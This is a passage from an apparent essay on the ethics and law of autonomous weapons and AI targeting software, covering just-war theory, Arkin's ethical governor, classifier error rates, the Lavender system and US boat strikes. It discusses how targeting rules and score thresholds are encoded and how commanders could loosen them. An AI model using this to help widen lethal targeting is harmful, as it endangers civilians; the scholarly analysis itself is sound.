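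McMahan thinks a law that allowed attacks on liable civilians, even in very limited circumstances, would be "disastrous", because unjust soldiers would claim the permission and just soldiers would use it too often. In *The Ethics of Killing in War*, he cites statements from both sides after Israel killed Sheikh Ahmed Yassin, the leader of Hamas, in 2004. An Israeli minister said that nobody had immunity, though McMahan notes that the remark is open to interpretation. Yassin's successor told followers that they could strike anywhere and by any means.

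Better software could weaken one of the main arguments for protecting liable civilians, which is that soldiers can seldom identify them. McMahan (2007) argues that respect for individual rights requires us to try to overcome the limits on our knowledge and the weaknesses of our institutions. As we do so, he expects the reasons for following some traditional principles of war to diminish and perhaps disappear. A commander whose software seemed to identify liable civilians could use this argument to demand permission to attack them.

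The argument from abuse would apply even if the software were accurate, because A could still lie about its cause and B could exaggerate a civilian's responsibility. Lazar's reasons for thinking that killing civilians is worse than killing soldiers would also still apply, except for the difficulty of identifying who is liable.

B can reduce the danger by applying the status test first. If a person is a protected civilian, the system returns "must not attack" and never estimates their responsibility. For soldiers, it can look only for reasons to spare them, such as youth or coercion. Such a system needs less information about civilians than one that searches a whole population for people who voted for the invasion or gave money to the army. But if B began to lose the war, its commanders would have a strong reason to remove the status test, and much of the software they needed to choose civilian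 targets would already exist.

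## Should machines receive the permissions that the law gives to soldiers?

McMahan thinks A's soldiers do wrong when they kill B's sentry, but he would keep a law that lets them do it. Both sides usually believe they are just, and no trusted judge can correct the mistaken side. Soldiers who expect punishment merely for fighting may also be afraid to surrender, and they have less reason to spare prisoners if killing them would add nothing to the punishment.

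The legal philosopher Jeremy Waldron warns that when philosophers point out that the law permits wrongful killing, they can weaken laws that are hard to replace. Soldiers who come to see the distinction between combatants and civilians as a convenient fiction may be more willing to violate it, and states at war are unlikely to agree on a better one.

Shue rejects the idea of a deeper morality that condemns what the law allows, and thinks that well-made laws of war are the right morality for war. His reason is that the laws help frightened people avoid mistakes. Drones don't feel fear, so someone could accept his view of soldiers and still question whether it applies to drones.

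### The argument from human excuses

Eggert (2022) argues in *Handle With Care* that the law's permissions should not extend to machines. She criticizes a standard that both sides of the debate over autonomous weapons often use. The roboticist Ron Arkin, for example, holds that these weapons should obey the same laws as humans or stay off the battlefield, and many critics want to ban them because they might break those laws. Eggert replies that a weapon could obey the law perfectly and still kill wrongfully on a massive scale. Russian soldiers act within their legal rights when they kill Ukrainian soldiers, and even when they kill civilians as a side effect, provided the deaths are not excessive compared with Russia's military advantage. She calls this morally absurd, because no harm is proportionate to an unjust goal.

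Her argument runs roughly as follows:

1. The law permits soldiers to kill some people who have done nothing to lose their right not to be killed.
2. We can justify this permission because human soldiers act under duress, in ignorance and in conditions that make careful thought nearly impossible. Many are not to blame for fighting on the wrong side, and it would be unfair to forbid blameless people to defend their lives.
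3. A machine cannot be innocent or culpable, and it does not struggle to do the right thing.
4. So this justification does not cover killings by machines.
5. Without some other justification, the law should not permit machines to kill people who have kept their rights, and obeying the present law is not enough.

One might reply that autonomous weapons are only weapons. Before launching a drone, A's commander may honestly believe that A is defending itself and may check that civilian deaths will not be excessive. On this view, if the law tolerates his mistake when he sends infantry, it should also tolerate it when he sends a drone. Eggert answers that a justification for letting people cause wrongful deaths does not automatically justify letting machines cause them. This is true, but it mostly shifts the burden of proof. Anyone who agrees with Wood that a drone merely executes a process the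 commander started will say that the commander's excuse covers the drone too.

Her argument is stronger if we consider when people make the decisions. An infantryman has seconds to decide whether to shoot, and someone may be shooting at him. The engineers who decide what a drone should do when it detects a cook have months and work in an office. They cannot claim to have been rushed or terrified, so the rule they write needs no allowance for either. They may still be deceived, since A's engineers hear the same government broadcasts as A's soldiers and may be just as sure that B started the war.

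Self-defence also applies differently to machines. It is hard to demand that a soldier under fire let himself be killed because his government is in the wrong. If a drone holds its fire and an enemy shoots it down, its owner loses equipment. But a drone that escorts a convoy also protects the drivers, who may be as blameless as any other soldiers.

### Which reasons apply to machines?

The second premise is incomplete because the law's permissions also rest on reasons other than human weakness. Eggert herself mentions the difficulty of establishing whose cause is just and the fear that any challenge would destabilize a fragile system. Sorting the main reasons shows how far her argument applies.

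| Reason for the present law | Does it apply to machines? |
|---|---|
| Soldiers decide in fear, haste and exhaustion | No, because designers write the rule in advance |
| Soldiers fight under threat of punishment | No |
| Blameless soldiers should be free to defend their lives | Only when the machine is protecting people |
| Soldiers cannot tell which enemies are liable | Yes, unless the machine has better information |
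| The two sides disagree about whose cause is just | Yes |
| Each side has less reason to obey if the other does not | Yes |
| Soldiers who expect punishment for fighting may not surrender | Only for the people who operate the machine |
| States would reject a law that left them unable to defend themselves | Yes |

Ignorance is the hardest reason to classify, because it can excuse a soldier who shoots the wrong person and also limits what any rule can achieve. A drone needs no excuse, but its sensors may reveal no more about a conscript's motives than a soldier's eyes would. A law requiring drones to spare coerced conscripts would then do little good unless it also required them to hold fire when a target's motives are unclear. Drones can follow that rule more easily than soldiers, who may be killed while they wait for certainty. Ignorance therefore gives us some reason to make the rules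 stricter for machines than for soldiers.

A law that gave B's drones more permissions than A's would fail, because the sides disagree about whose cause is just and the law needs reciprocity. But these are only reasons to treat the two sides alike, which a strict law can do as well as a lenient one. If neither side's drones may fire on people, nobody has to decide who started the war, and neither side has to follow a rule that favours its enemy. Human weakness helps to explain why the present law, besides treating both sides alike, permits so much killing. Eggert's argument removes that part of the case for wide permissions but doesn't affect the case for symmetry.

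The last reason in the table still favours wide permissions. If B has few soldiers and many drones, a strict law for drones could cause it to lose the war, and states that expect to be in B's position will be reluctant to accept one.

As for Waldron's worry, a stricter law for machines would leave the existing protections in place. Eggert also insists on keeping the ban on attacking civilians. Her argument for the new law is more dangerous than the law itself, because soldiers may conclude from it that the rules they follow permit murder.

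### Four ways to make the law stricter

Eggert does not try to settle whether states should ban autonomous weapons altogether. If they do not, she sees several possibilities.

A separate law for machines would let autonomous weapons harm people only when the targets were "overwhelmingly likely" to be liable, while soldiers would keep the present law. Eggert thinks this may be hopelessly impractical. States would need different laws for different weapons, a definition of autonomy that allows for degrees, and a way to establish individual liability. Liability also usually depends on whose cause is just, so opposing states that signed the same law would apply it in opposite ways.

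Eggert finds a larger role for human rights law more attractive. Human rights law protects people as individuals, so it comes closer to the liability view than the law of war does. It also applies outside war. Sri Lanka's delegation made this point at UN talks in 2021, arguing that police or counterterrorism forces might use the same weapons. But there is fierce disagreement about how the two bodies of law fit together, and states would have to accept a much larger change than a new rule about one kind of weapon.

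Until the law protects individual rights better, states could limit autonomous weapons to attacking physical property rather than people. This would protect soldiers less than it seems to. Suppose state A's drone identifies state B's field kitchen as a military vehicle and destroys it with an army cook inside. The drone has targeted only property, and A does not have to weigh the cook's death because the law's proportionality rule does not count harm to soldiers.

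Machines could be permitted to use only non-lethal force, with existing weapons that incapacitate people using sound waves or lasers that do not blind. What happens after someone is incapacitated would matter as much as the weapon. If B's drone stuns A's sentry and B's infantry then captures him, the rule has saved his life, but if the infantry shoots him, the drone has only made him easier to kill.

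Eggert also denies that human control solves the problem. Many states want a person to supervise autonomous weapons so that their use complies with the law, but a person can supervise a lawful killing that is morally wrong. Her paper is about autonomous weapons, but this point also applies to decision-support systems. Exhaustion or deception may excuse an officer who approves a strike on B's cook. Neither excuse applies to the software that put the cook on the list, and its designers have fewer excuses than the officer.

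Under the Martens Clause in Additional Protocol I, civilians and combatants remain protected by "the principles of humanity" and "the dictates of public conscience" where no agreement covers a case. Eggert notes that the clause has become important in the debate over autonomous weapons because no treaty deals specifically with them. Since the clause mentions combatants, it offers some legal basis for asking how machines should treat soldiers, but it is too vague to settle whether a drone must spare a soldier who works as a cook.

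### Can a soldier give a machine permission to kill?

Like the revisionists, Eggert assumes that many soldiers keep their right not to be killed. In *Autonomous Weapons Systems and the Moral Equality of Combatants*, Skerker, Purves and Jenkins start from the traditional view that soldiers on both sides may kill each other, but conclude that machines may not kill soldiers. They want to explain why many people find it more horrifying to be killed by a robot than by a person. Some of them believe in the moral equality of combatants, but they do not fully defend it.

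Their explanation compares armies to police forces. Everyone has a duty to support decent institutions, at home and abroad, and this means giving up some rights against those institutions' officials. If a foreign police officer properly gives a tourist an order, the tourist must obey and is not wronged. Similarly, soldiers give up their right not to be attacked by enemy soldiers who represent a basically just state and follow the rules of war. This applies to both sides because no international body can say definitively which war is just. But soldiers do not give up their right to life altogether, since anybody would then be allowed to kill them.

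Skerker and colleagues argue that people can give up their right not to be attacked only to someone capable of having duties. Beyond following rules, the recipient must have interests of their own, recognize moral reasons and understand why other people's lives matter. A client who lets her accountant read her financial records has not let him send them to another firm, and an executive cannot hand over a negotiation to his seven-year-old daughter. On this view, officers who have permission to attack an enemy sentry likewise cannot pass that permission on to a machine. An officer may shoot the sentry with a rifle, because the officer chooses the target. But an officer who launches a weapon that chooses its own targets wrongs the sentry if it kills him.

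Skerker and colleagues argue that even a future weapon that recognized surrender and obeyed the law of war at least as well as people do could not understand the gravity of killing, because it would have no life to lose and no projects it cared about. A missile officer on a submarine can understand that gravity even if he never sees the people he kills. On this view, an enemy would also wrong soldiers by sending trained dogs or children to kill them.

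Skerker and colleagues' argument faces a dilemma. If the weapon is too simple to follow the moral rules of war, it is just a tool, and the officer is the one who kills. If it is sophisticated enough to follow them, it may be a moral agent, and soldiers could give it permission after all. Skerker and colleagues accept the point about simple weapons. They answer the point about sophisticated ones by distinguishing the ways soldiers go wrong. A soldier may mistake a camera for a gun, react a moment too late, or know all the facts and still make a bad moral judgement. A machine could outperform soldiers just by seeing better and reacting faster, without being able to make moral judgements.

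This shows that good behaviour does not prove moral agency. But it puts simple and sophisticated weapons on opposite sides of an important line, with strange results near it. If a landmine, which kills whoever steps on it, counts as a simple tool, B's sentry has no special complaint about being killed by one. He would have a complaint about a drone that first checked whether he was raising his hands, although he would be safer facing the drone.

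The argument also depends on the traditional view that soldiers give up their protection by taking on a role, which lets us ask to whom they gave it. McMahan thinks they lose it by being responsible for an unjust threat. On his view, they have not given it to anyone in particular, so the argument would not stop B's drones from killing those of A's soldiers who are liable. Skerker and colleagues also limit their account to volunteers, and say that extending it to conscripts such as A's cook would require a more complex argument.

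This objection mostly does not apply to decision-support systems and language models, because an officer who considers a recommended target and orders the strike has made the decision. It is less clear whether an officer who approves one target after another without examining them has done so.

### Do machines share out the risk fairly?

In *Just War and Robots' Killings*, Simpson and Müller (2015) argue that using autonomous weapons can be permissible. They are responding to the philosopher Robert Sparrow, who thinks nobody would be responsible for some of these weapons' killings. He argues that the designers cannot predict what a learning weapon will do, the commander cannot control it, and nobody can punish a machine. Simpson and Müller reply with the example of Joseph Kony, whose Lord's Resistance Army abducted and armed children in central Africa. The children may not be fully responsible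 for the people they killed, but Kony and his lieutenants are. People who send out an incompetent weapon are responsible in the same way.

Simpson and Müller then compare weapons to bridges, which engineers build to a required degree of reliability, or "tolerance level". If a once-in-300-years flood destroys a bridge, people may die without anyone being to blame. For an autonomous weapon, the tolerance level would specify how reliably it must attack only legitimate targets. Suppose a permissible weapon attacks one civilian for every hundred combatants. The civilian's rights would still count, and someone might owe compensation, but nobody would be to blame for the death.

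Whether *any* such error rate is permissible depends on who bears the risk. B's drones make B's soldiers safer, and it would be unfair to achieve this by putting A's civilians in more danger. Simpson and Müller illustrate the problem with a population of 20 million, in which each person has a 1 in 500,000 chance of dying, so that we should expect 40 deaths. They consider four policies, taking the first two from the philosopher James Lenman:

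| Policy | Risk of death under the policy | Expected deaths |
|---|---|---|
| E | 1 in 1 million for everyone | 20 |
| F | 1 in 19 million for 19 million people, 1 in 100,000 for the other million | 11 |
| G | None for 10 million people, 1 in 1 million for the other 10 million | 10 |
| H | 1 in 2 million for everyone | 10 |

Policy F saves more lives than Policy E, but it makes a million people five times as likely to die for the sake of the rest. Policy G is also unequal, but it makes everyone safer. Policy H would be fairer than G, but it isn't possible with autonomous weapons, because replacing soldiers with machines eliminates the soldiers' risk and leaves civilians with some.

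Simpson and Müller conclude that autonomous weapons are acceptable only if they work like policy G. An army that includes them must expose A's civilians to a lower risk of unjust death than an all-human army would, and that risk must be as low as is technologically feasible. They expected some weapons to meet both conditions, such as machines that patrol the border of eastern Ukraine and recognize Russian armour and artillery by their heat and shape.

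They say they are neutral about who is liable in war, distinguish combatants from civilians for simplicity, and think readers can easily substitute another distinction. But the substitution can change the conclusion. On the liability view, the two risks must also cover soldiers who have kept their rights, and nearly all of B's soldiers have. A could then use drones only if they endangered B's soldiers less than a human invasion force would. An invader who buys drones to win is unlikely to meet this condition. B could meet it much more easily, since it only has to reduce the risk to A's civilians and non-liable soldiers.

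The comparison also assumes that the war would happen anyway. If drones make A's government more willing to invade, B's people should compare the risk from drones with the risk they face in peacetime. Simpson and Müller treat this as a serious objection that they have not answered. They add that autonomous weapons undermine McMahan's hope that soldiers will refuse to fight in unjust wars, because a government that cannot persuade its soldiers to invade might still be able to send machines. Their slogan is "Regulate; don't ban", but they claim to have defended only two necessary conditions for using these weapons justly.

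They doubt that being killed by a machine will always seem disrespectful. Shoppers were reluctant to use self-checkout terminals but got used to them, and hardly anyone now thinks artillery insults its victims more than face-to-face combat does. Familiarity could well remove much of the horror that Skerker and colleagues set out to explain. It would not affect their argument about permission, because it would not give a machine the ability to have duties.

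### Programming a killing and carrying it out

*Getting machines to do your dirty work* (Francis and Karhu, 2023) argues that it is sometimes permissible to program a machine to do something that would be wrong for a person to do. It therefore rejects what it calls the Reduction to Acts Thesis, the seemingly natural view that we should program a machine to do whatever a person ought to do in the same situation.

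One of their reasons is that people can know in advance how a machine will behave, which can influence what they do. Suppose A is considering whether to put kidnapped teenagers around its artillery. If A knows that B's drones will fire anyway, it has less reason to kidnap them. Programming the drones to fire might therefore protect teenagers overall. However, a soldier who finds the teenagers already beside the guns cannot prevent the kidnapping by shooting.

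Their other reason is that when designers write a program, they do not know whom it will harm or benefit. A targeting rule might lower the risk to every villager near the front, so the designers could justify it to each of them. But during an attack, the same rule might kill one villager, and a soldier who could see her might not be able to justify killing her for the sake of the others.

Eggert holds that machines lack some of the excuses people have, while Francis and Karhu hold that programmers may have justifications that soldiers lack. Both views could be right, and the rules for machines would then be stricter than the rules for soldiers in some cases and looser in others. But these justifications give little support to an invader such as A. B's cook gains nothing from a rule that lets A's drones kill cooks, so A could not justify the rule to the cook even before anyone knew who would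 die. Relying on the argument from deterrence is also risky for B. If A doubts that B's drones will fire, or fails to learn how they work, it will kidnap the teenagers and the drones will kill them.

### A ban on machines that target people

Eggert's suggestion that machines should attack only property is close to the ICRC's proposed ban on autonomous weapons whose target profile represents people. Such a ban would treat A and B alike, without anyone needing to know who was responsible for the war. It would give Skerker and colleagues much of what they want, since it would stop officers from sending machines to hunt soldiers. It would also permit Simpson and Müller's most promising examples, because an autonomous weapon could still destroy tanks and artillery. However, the crews inside would still be in danger, and a defender facing infantry on foot would need a person to choose each target.

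States discussed autonomous weapons in Geneva in November 2026, at the Seventh Review Conference of the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons. Before the meeting, Austria, Belgium, Brazil, Ireland, Mexico, New Zealand and Panama proposed negotiating rules to prevent or limit killing by machines without human control or accountability, according to ABC News' *Nations at UN talks on AI killer robots agree to more talks* (2026). About 100 countries wanted binding rules, according to Geo News' *States agree to UN talks aiming to regulate 'killer robots' by 2028* (2026), but the treaty's 128 parties decide by consensus, so the United States, Russia and Israel could block them.

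Some countries objected to the word "negotiate", so the parties' compromise refers to the "elaboration" of an instrument, as conference president Julien Thoni explains in The New Indian Express's *Countries open path towards 'killer robots' pact* (2026). The ICRC (2026) regretted the lack of a clear and immediate mandate to negotiate binding rules. On 3 December, *Machines should not make life and death decisions* (2026), a post on the ICRC's law and policy blog, called on states to revisit a specific ban on autonomous weapons that target people.

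Thoni expects the new process to work out "which weapons can be forbidden according to international humanitarian law" and which ones states can regulate instead. The experts would then judge machines by the same law that Eggert considers inadequate for machines. A drone that reliably distinguished soldiers from civilians and recognized surrender might pass their test, and A could then lawfully use it to kill B's cook.

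## How would a status rule be written into a system?

To build such a drone, A's engineers would have to turn each question in the status rule into something that sensors can detect or people can enter beforehand. A camera can't detect membership of an army directly, so they would have to use evidence of it, such as a uniform that a camera can detect or an enlistment recorded in a personnel file.

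| Legal question | What sensors can detect | What people have to supply |
|---|---|---|
| Is the person *hors de combat*? | Raised hands, a dropped weapon, a white flag, a body that no longer moves | Who controls the area |
| Is the person a medic or chaplain? | A red cross or red crescent on an armband or vehicle | Positions of medical units |
| Does the person belong to the enemy's armed forces? | Uniform, insignia, type of weapon or vehicle | Which force is the enemy, what its members wear, membership records |
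| Is a civilian taking a direct part in hostilities? | Firing, marking a target, carrying ammunition towards the front | Where the front is and which side the act helps |
| Could the attacker safely capture the person? | Distance, exits, visible weapons | Positions of friendly troops |
| Have planners taken precautions, and would civilian harm be excessive? | People and buildings inside the blast area | The target's military value and a limit on civilian losses |

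Heller argues in *The Concept of "the Human" in the Critique of Autonomous Weapons* that machines can handle more of this than critics expect, because the law mostly depends on what people visibly wear and do. Recognizing a uniform is an object-recognition task, and Heller, like Wood, thinks recognizing surrender is too. A ship surrenders by ceasing fire and lowering its flag, and an aircraft by waggling its wings. A soldier who raises his hands is protected even if the enemy suspects a trick, and a drone can wait to see whether he reaches for his rifle. Most direct participation is also visible, as when a civilian fires at troops or brings them ammunition.

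In Heller's hardest case, taken from Human Rights Watch, two children are playing with toy guns near a soldier, and their frightened mother runs after them, shouting. Software might recognize the toys or translate the shouts. But if the guns look real and the words are ambiguous, Heller concedes in his 2023 paper that a person would see that the children are playing more easily than software would. Newer models that interpret a whole scene may have narrowed that gap.

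His figures for recognition are limited evidence of how well a system would identify soldiers in combat. One commercial system sorted photographs of consumer goods, including clothes, into a thousand categories with 94.78 per cent accuracy, about the same as people. A muddy soldier at dusk is harder to classify. Bo adds in *Countering the “Humans vs. AWS” Narrative and the Inevitable Accountability Gaps* that an accuracy rate measured on one sample may not hold in new circumstances. According to Bo, many states accept that it is still difficult to train systems to recognize people who are wounded, surrendering or no longer taking part in hostilities.

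Location and records help, but neither is enough to establish a person's status. A civilian cleaner inside a barracks is still a civilian, and a personnel list may include someone who left the army last month. If B's cook has taken off his uniform jacket, the video from A's drone may show only a man stirring a pot. Unless other information shows that he is a soldier, the presumption of civilian status protects him.

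A language model usually has no sensors of its own. When a staff officer writes that the men at certain coordinates are enemy soldiers, the model can request the officer's evidence or compare the statement with other documents, but it cannot observe the men directly.

### Arkin's ethical governor

Ron Arkin developed the first detailed design for such a rule between 2007 and 2009. He called it an "ethical governor", after the device that keeps a steam engine within safe limits. The governor is a filter between the software that proposes a robot's next action and the parts that carry it out. If a proposed attack fails the governor's tests, the governor blocks it and reports the reason.

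The law enters the system as a list of logical conditions. One of them, for example, prohibits an attack if the target is close to a cultural landmark. Prohibitions from the law of war stay in long-term memory, and changing them requires a special two-key permission. The rules of engagement, which are a commander's orders about when to use force on a particular mission, go into short-term memory. An attack proceeds only if it meets five conditions:

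1. The robot has authority to use lethal force, military necessity exists, and someone has assumed responsibility.
2. The system's certainty about what the target is exceeds a threshold that people set before the mission.
3. No prohibition applies.
4. At least one rule of engagement requires the attack.
5. The system can find a weapon and a release point that keep the expected damage within the limit for a target of that importance.

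The fourth condition makes the governor stricter than the law, which permits many attacks that no order requires. The fifth avoids the part of proportionality that Heller considers hardest for machines, judging an attack's military value. People rate the target's importance from one to five, and a table gives the damage allowed at each level.

Arkin's team tested the design on a simulated drone. In one scenario, the drone finds enemy soldiers at a funeral, and the governor blocks the attack because a cemetery counts as a cultural landmark. The soldiers would not have had this protection in an open field. In the other, an enemy convoy stands between a hospital, a block of flats and a taxi. The governor finds a release point that spares both buildings, although the bomb may kill the people in the taxi. The weapon data and the damage table were hypothetical.

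In the conclusion of his first report, Arkin calls these steps "very preliminary and subject to major revision" (quoted in Schneier 2008, *Ethics of Autonomous Military Robots*). The largest gap is in the second condition. Arkin assumed that sensors would eventually identify targets accurately enough, and designed the governor to act on those identifications. *Criticizing Ethics According to Artificial Intelligence* (2024) objects that someone or something has to classify the situation before a coded rule can apply to it.

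Later designs add to the governor without closing this gap. *An architecture for ethical robots* (2016) proposes an "Ethical Layer" that evaluates a robot's planned behaviour before it acts. This design suits an ethics based on consequences better than one based on legal categories. *Mechanical Conscience* (2026) lists other successors, including methods for proving mathematically that a governor follows its rules and hybrids that combine learned estimates of risk with explicit obligations. Its own proposal scores a system's whole course of behaviour, so that many small deviations add up to a warning.

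*Law at the Speed of AI* (2026) proposes turning rules of engagement and the commander's intent into executable clauses reviewed by a legal officer. For some classes of attack, several designated officers would each have to return an "allow" verdict, so one compromised component could not authorize force on its own. The proposal leaves lethal autonomous weapons to a later paper, and its worked example is a search-and-rescue drone.

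DARPA, the Pentagon's research agency, has taken up the related problem of measurement. Its *Autonomy Standards and Ideals with Military Operational Values* describes a programme, ASIMOV, that would rate how ethically difficult a military scenario is and how well an autonomous system performs in it. According to Military & Aerospace Electronics' *Wanted*, the programme develops benchmarks, not autonomous systems or their algorithms.

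### How much doubt is too much?

The governor's threshold should be compared with the probability that a flagged person is a fighter, which is the probability that matters in law. Suppose that 5 per cent of the adults in a district are fighters without uniforms, and that a classifier flags 90 per cent of the fighters and 5 per cent of the civilians. A flagged person is then about 49 per cent likely to be a fighter. This probability is easy to confuse with the 90 per cent chance that the system flags a fighter.

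Among 10,000 adults there are 500 fighters and 9,500 civilians. The system flags 450 of the fighters and 475 of the civilians, so a flagged person is a fighter with a probability of 450/925, or about 49 per cent. In general, if *p* is the proportion of fighters, *d* the detection rate and *a* the rate of false alarms, Bayes' theorem gives:

P(fighter, given a flag) = *pd* / (*pd* + (1 − *p*)*a*)

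The next table keeps the detection rate at 90 per cent and changes the other two numbers.

| Fighters among adults | False alarms among civilians | Fighters flagged per 10,000 adults | Civilians flagged per 10,000 adults | Chance that a flagged person is a fighter |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5% | 5% | 450 | 475 | 49% |
| 5% | 1% | 450 | 95 | 83% |
| 5% | 0.25% | 450 | 24 | 95% |
| 1% | 1% | 90 | 99 | 48% |
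| 95% | 5% | 8,550 | 25 | 99.7% |

The last row describes a place like an army camp, where the system from the first row is almost always right. In a town, the same software can be wrong more than half the time. A commander cannot work out which result to expect from a test report that gives only detection and false-alarm rates.

A second check can help greatly if its errors are independent of the first's. If another classifier with the same error rates examined the 925 flagged people in the first row, it would flag 405 fighters and about 24 civilians, which raises the probability that a flagged person is a fighter to about 94 per cent. But if both classifiers use the same phone data, they will tend to make the same mistakes, and the second will add little.

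The law sets no figure, and the ICRC's standard of reasonably achievable certainty does not determine which row to use. A 49 per cent chance that the flagged person is a fighter clearly fails, because that person is more likely to be a civilian. At 83 per cent, about one flagged person in six is a civilian. An infantryman under fire may have to act on odds like these, but they are much harder to justify for a planned strike on a man whom a drone could watch for another week.

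A fixed certainty threshold therefore cannot implement the whole duty to verify targets. Arkin's design lets a robot gather more information when its certainty is too low, but doesn't make it keep looking once its certainty passes the threshold. The duty continues past that point, so a system that follows it would also need to assess whether it could wait with little risk or loss.

According to Bo, states have not agreed on a tolerable error rate for a whole weapon either. Bo asks whether an error rate of 50 or 70 per cent would make a weapon inherently indiscriminate. Bo also cites the researcher Arthur Holland Michel, who thinks that even 99.9 per cent accuracy would not be enough if the military could not explain how the system applies the law in the remaining cases.

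Mistaken flags also distort the proportionality test. An attacker who believes the 475 flagged civilians are fighters will not count their deaths as civilian harm, so the estimate of civilian losses will be too low where the classifier is bad.

### Is human error the right baseline?

Heller argues that autonomous weapons should comply with the law at least as well as human soldiers do. He thinks critics compare machines with an imaginary soldier who sees accurately, reasons calmly and controls his fear. In the toy-gun case, a real soldier might be a new recruit who has not slept for 36 hours and is terrified of being killed. If that soldier would shoot the children more often than a drone would, Heller sees no reason to prefer the soldier.

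Bo replies that nobody can make the comparison properly because statistics on human error in targeting are lacking. The comparison also assumes that a mistake belongs to either a person or a machine. In practice, people choose and label the training data, software proposes a target, and an officer approves it partly because the software proposed it. If the target turns out to be a civilian, the error belongs to the whole process.

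Heller is right that a demand for perfection would rule out soldiers too. But even with good statistics, errors per decision would be a poor baseline, because software can change how many decisions an army makes. Suppose officers choose 100 targets by hand and get 10 per cent of them wrong, while software proposes 1,000 and gets 5 per cent wrong. The software has half the error rate, yet it leads to 50 mistaken attacks instead of 10.

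In a fiercely critical opinion article, *Israel's leaders vowed to wipe out Gaza. AI made it possible*, Ben Daniel (2026) argues that something like this happened in Gaza, and that greater precision became an argument for using more force. The Israeli army said it had attacked 15,000 targets in the first 35 days of the war, more than twice as many as in the whole 51-day war of 2014. By those figures the campaign was much larger, but we can't tell from them how much of the increase was due to software.

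Simpson and Müller's test compares civilians' risk under an army with autonomous weapons to their risk under an all-human army, so it takes into account how many attacks each army makes. It needs the missing statistics even more than Heller's test does, because someone has to estimate how many attacks the all-human army would have made.

### Soldiers who cannot hurt the machine

Umbrello and Wood, in *Autonomous Weapons Systems and the Contextual Nature of Hors de Combat Status*, argue that whether someone is *hors de combat* depends partly on who is attacking. They think the ICRC's older commentary should describe the protected adversary as "powerless", meaning unable to harm the enemy, rather than "defenceless".

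Their main example is set in the 1991 Gulf War. A column of Coalition tanks meets an Iraqi platoon in the desert, far from anyone else. The Iraqis have rifles, which cannot damage a tank, and no visible radio. Umbrello and Wood think the Iraqis can count as *hors de combat*, although they are healthy and armed and have not surrendered, so the tank crews may drive past, disarm them or take them prisoner, but may not kill them. If Coalition infantry are walking beside the tanks, however, the Iraqis are lawful targets again. They are at least as outmatched as before, but they are no longer powerless because they can shoot the infantry.

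The same reasoning applies to drones. An autonomous Reaper flying to another target might pass over a company of heavily armed fighters who cannot harm it. It should arguably spare them if it is alone, but it may attack if it is escorting Navy SEALs on the ground.

One objection is that armies routinely bomb people who cannot fight back, such as tank crews on a train far behind the front. Umbrello and Wood admit they have no direct answer. They point out that the law is already inconsistent, because it protects a soldier knocked unconscious in battle but not one asleep in barracks. They would protect the crews on the train if every bridge to the front were down and likely to stay down.

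That qualification is a problem for the drone case, because the fighters in the hills cannot hurt the Reaper today but may come down and attack a village tomorrow. Umbrello and Wood accept that people in a position to harm others may still be in combat, and that reasonable people will disagree about when someone is in an enemy's power. Their rule therefore protects fewer soldiers than the first examples suggest, but it still goes well beyond how armies now read the law. Oddly, it would also let an army make protected soldiers lawful targets by sending a vulnerable infantryman along with its drone.

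Even a narrow version would change the specification, because the input *k* would have to include facts about the attacker, such as the machine's armour and the position of friendly troops. A's sentry might be powerless against a heavily armoured robot but able to shoot down a small drone, so B would need a different standard for each. The answer could also change from day to day. Umbrello and Wood would let an army treat all enemy fighters except the wounded and surrendering as in combat while it is taking a city, but would protect many more people once it controls the streets. They conclude that commanders must be able to change a weapon's targeting rules quickly, but that power would also let a commander loosen the rules.

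### Who tells the system who the enemy is?

In a war between two states, uniforms and enlistment records identify most soldiers as combatants before any software runs. When a state fights people without uniforms, someone on its own side has to decide who belongs to the enemy. A status rule then protects civilians only as far as those decisions are accurate.

The best-known case is Lavender, a system that scored people in Gaza for how likely they were to belong to armed groups. Abraham (2024) reported in *'Lavender'* that the Israeli army had used it to mark tens of thousands of people as suspects, with little human oversight. According to Bo, regularly changing phone numbers was one of the indicators that could lead to a person being classed as a combatant. But people also change phones when they lose one or flee their homes. One of Abraham's sources described spending about 20 seconds on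 each target before authorizing a bombing, just to make sure the target was male.

In the invented district, this check achieves little. If all the fighters are men and half of the 475 wrongly flagged civilians are women, limiting the list to men removes about 238 civilians, but about a third of the people still on it are civilians.

The army rejects much of this account. *NAZA*, a film that Abraham made with Rachel Szor, renewed the dispute in September 2026. CNA's *Israel army rejects testimonies in film about AI-powered killing in Gaza* (2026) reports that the film draws on conversations with 24 military or intelligence whistleblowers, whose identities it protects. Ben Kimon's *Nearly month after controversy, IDF hits back at ‘NAZA’ film* (2026) reports that on 1 October the army denied letting AI select targets or approving strikes that risked 500 civilian deaths. According to Shapiro's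 *NAZA used Gaza war evidence from staff not fully qualified to testify* (2026), the army also argued that some of the witnesses were not fully qualified to testify.

Neither side had changed its position by early December. The film and the 2024 report share an author and rely on anonymous sources, so neither independently confirms the other. The army's denial leaves open how much the software influenced the officers who selected the targets. In *Civilian harm is pre-programmed into the system* (2026), the researchers Taylor Kate Woodcock and Rainer Rehak discuss an analysis that found that Lavender violated international humanitarian law.

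A score also makes it easy for commanders to create more targets. They can lower the score at which someone counts as a member, which changes what the rule "attack only members of the armed group" means without changing its wording. The people this adds to the list are those about whom the evidence is weakest.

In the second case, a government assigns status by declaration, which needs no classifier. Since September 2025, the US military has attacked boats in the Caribbean and the Pacific that it says were carrying drugs. The Trump administration told Congress that the United States was in an armed conflict with drug cartels and called the suspected smugglers "unlawful combatants". Turse (2025) keeps a count of the declared strikes in *The U.S. Has Now Killed More Than 200 People* and describes the dead as civilians.

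The campaign continues. By 20 September, it had killed 231 people in 69 strikes, according to CBS News' *4 killed in U.S. strike on alleged drug-smuggling boat in Caribbean* (2026). A strike around the end of November killed six people after a month without attacks (*US Boat Strike Kills Six After Month-Long Pause*, 2026). By 1 December, the military had killed at least 249 people and destroyed at least 81 vessels (Rios, Schmitz and Stiles, *US military strikes on alleged drug vessels have killed at least 249*, 2026).

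Suppose an autonomous weapon were programmed with the status rule and the government's label for these crews. It could identify each boat correctly, wait for signs of surrender, confirm that no other vessel was nearby and then kill everyone on board. The presumption of civilian status would not stop it, because there would be no doubt about who was on the boat. But it is doubtful whether there is an armed conflict at all. If there is not, the law of war gives no permission to kill, and smuggling is a matter for the police. Even if there is one, the ICRC's test of membership requires a lasting combat role, which carrying drugs does not obviously involve.

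Arkin's two-key lock would not prevent this, because it protects the encoded law but not the label, which enters the system as data. If several officers each had to give a separate "allow" verdict, they could stop a colleague who acted alone, but not a government whose policy they all follow.

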